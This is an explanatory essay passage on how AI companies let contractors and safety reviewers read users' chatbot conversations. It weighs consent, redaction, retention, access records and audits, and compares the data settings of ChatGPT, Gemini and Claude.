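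A human decision can still be a bad one. OpenAI's staff read Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations, and the company decided not to report her. A reviewer with hundreds of flags to clear may also just confirm the software's flag. Reviewers can therefore take responsibility for a decision only if they have enough time to read the case and the authority to reject the flag. If those conditions hold, the argument justifies reading a chat before acting against its writer, but it doesn't apply to raters, who take no action against anyone.

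### What users lose when someone reads

The most obvious objection is that users did not expect people to read their conversations. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing them. Tech Times reports that users routinely ask the chatbot to keep secrets. Even if the chatbot agrees, the company can still send the text to a rater.

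A company can answer this objection by telling users plainly that people may read their conversations. Some users would then stop confiding, which would be a real loss. But if a company avoids a plain notice because it expects users to object, it can hardly claim that they have agreed. It can defend reading without agreement for safety reviews, because another person may be in danger, but it has no comparable defense for ratings.

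Another objection is that being read is itself part of the harm, even if the reader never learns who wrote the text and nothing happens afterward. The survey respondent who told an AI about childhood embarrassments would not share them where people would read them. The argument that users cannot suffer if they never find out would also justify a landlord secretly reading a tenant's diary and putting it back.

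Yet people do not always mind a reader. Some of Slack's patients confided in a computer because they wanted their doctor to know. Much of the harm of hidden review seems to come from people losing the choice of who reads their words, so asking for consent would remove much of it. Someone who agrees to share their chats with raters has not been deceived about being read.

Reviewers can also leak what they read, as happened when a journalist saw real users' prompts for the Project Lily report. The public learned something important from the leak, but those users had not agreed to let a contractor or a journalist read their prompts. Companies respond with confidentiality rules. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company intentionally limits what personal information contractors see, although those working on personalization may access some of it. Confidentiality rules deter leaks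 and allow punishment afterward, but they cannot undo what a reader has already learned.

The work can also harm the reviewers. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had labeled graphic descriptions of abuse and violence for OpenAI, and that some said the work had traumatized them. People who rate ChatGPT's tone usually see milder material, and Tech Times notes that Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats and self-harm. But an ordinary conversation can turn to suicide without warning. Companies can limit reviewers' hours, pay for counseling, and use software to handle material that no person needs to see.

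Software seems able to apply some of Project Lily's criteria without people reading the logs. A program can count emojis, and a model can notice when a chatbot claims to be a chef. Subtle flattery is harder to detect, and someone still has to check whether the model detects it correctly. It therefore makes sense for people to settle unclear cases and check samples of the rest. They would then read far fewer private conversations than if they rated everything.

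### What access rules protect and what they cost

Companies can give staff partial access to the logs. Each of the following rules limits a different part of the harm.

| Rule | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only after a flag | Chats that software considers harmless | Raters and auditors cannot see ordinary chats or find missed cases |
| Redaction | The writer's identity | Lost context, and some details still get through |
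| Opt-in consent | The user's choice of reader | Fewer chats, and probably fewer painful ones |
| Short retention | Old chats, from thieves and courts | Lost evidence for appeals and investigations |
| Access records | Chats that staff have no reason to open | Little, but someone has to examine the records |
| Outside audit | Users, from a company that ignores its own rules | Money, and perhaps another reader |
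| Plain notice at disclosure | The chance to stop before revealing something | Some people stop confiding |

Reading chats only after they are flagged suits safety work, but it protects users less than it seems to, because the company decides what gets flagged. If the software flags every mention of drinking, reviewers may read a large share of the most private chats without breaking the rule. Users could judge the protection only if the company published how many chats it flags and for what reasons.

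Redaction is the main protection in Project Lily, and its limits can be measured. OpenAI has released a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that masks eight types of information, including names, addresses, phone numbers, dates and passwords. On a standard test, it found about 98 percent of the private items. If each conversation contained ten such items and the filter had an independent 2 percent chance of missing each one, about 18 percent of conversations would still contain at least one after filtering (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The filter may do worse on real chats, because it can miss uncommon identifiers and is less reliable on short texts.

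None of the filter's eight types covers illnesses, jobs or family history, so people who know Tom, the invented paramedic, could still recognize his story even with the names masked. OpenAI writes that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends keeping human review for sensitive medical, legal and financial uses, so someone may have to read those conversations to protect the people in them from other readers.

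Opt-in consent gives users back the choice, and it suits ratings because nobody is in danger if a user refuses. A company could ask separately about the most intimate chats, and pay people who agree, to reduce the shortage of painful material. However, chats from people who opt in are a less representative sample.

Shorter retention mainly protects against readers outside the company, because a company cannot hand over logs it has deleted. OpenAI says The New York Times demanded 1.4 billion private ChatGPT conversations in their copyright dispute before demanding 20 million. But a user who wants to appeal a ban may need the log, and so may a family trying to understand a death. Human review can also lead to longer retention, as at Google, which keeps reviewed chats even after users delete them.

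Access records help a company catch an employee who looks up a former partner. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content and gives staff privacy training before granting them access. Users would benefit more if they could see the record. A company could tell users when someone has read one of their chats and why, delaying the notice if it might put another person in danger. OpenAI does not promise such notice on its help page.

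Europe will soon require some outside checks. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Services in that tier must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover duties under the act, such as reducing risks to users, so they may not examine how contractors handle chats. An auditor who did examine this could often use access records and redaction tests without reading many conversations.

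A plain notice that people may read the conversation does the most good when the user can still act on it. A short message in the chat could warn someone before they describe an affair, but it could also feel like a rejection to someone about to mention suicide. The notice would probably deter fewer people from talking if it came with a choice, such as a button that keeps raters from reading the conversation.

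Opt-in consent with redaction is probably the best combination for ratings, because it protects both the user's choice and identity. Safety reviews cannot depend on consent, so they need narrow flags, access records and a ban on using the chats for anything else. Auditors can work with small, redacted samples, and with volunteers' chats where those are representative enough.

### Current settings and opt-outs

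None of the three largest American providers that publish detailed settings uses that combination. The table shows their rules for personal accounts in late 2026.

| Service | Use of chats to improve models | How to stop it | What people may still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Data controls or privacy portal; temporary chats | Chats needed for abuse, support or legal matters; chats the user rates |
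| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity"; temporary chats | Chats needed for safety; feedback and recent chats |
| Claude | Yes, unless the user opts out | Account settings; incognito chats | Chats flagged for safety; chats the user reports |

Opting out of ChatGPT's training affects only new conversations. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Someone who gives a thumbs up to thank ChatGPT for advice about a miscarriage may therefore allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from business accounts unless the organization opts in, and a parent may control the setting on a teenager's linked account.

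Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can shorten this to three months. If "Keep activity" is off and the user sends feedback, Google also collects the previous 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years, separately from the user's account. A user who complains about one reply can therefore expose what they wrote hours earlier about something else.

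Anthropic's setting is harder to classify. Constantin says its human review applies to users who switch the setting on. But ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic train on chats "unless you opt out". In 2025, Anthropic told existing users to choose by September 28, and *Anthropic Privacy Update* reports that it keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years. Requiring a choice is better than a hidden default, but under the legal text, silence does not count as a refusal.

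Anthropic says it may use flagged chats to enforce its rules, improve its internal safety models or advance its safety research, even when Claude users have opted out. These purposes need different justifications. A threat may justify reading a chat to protect someone. Once a reviewer has dismissed the flag as a mistake, that reason no longer applies, and using the chat for research should require the user's permission.

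None of the settings in the table stops safety reviewers from reading a chat. A user who wants no one at the company to be able to read it has to run a model on their own device or use a sealed service whose protections work as promised.
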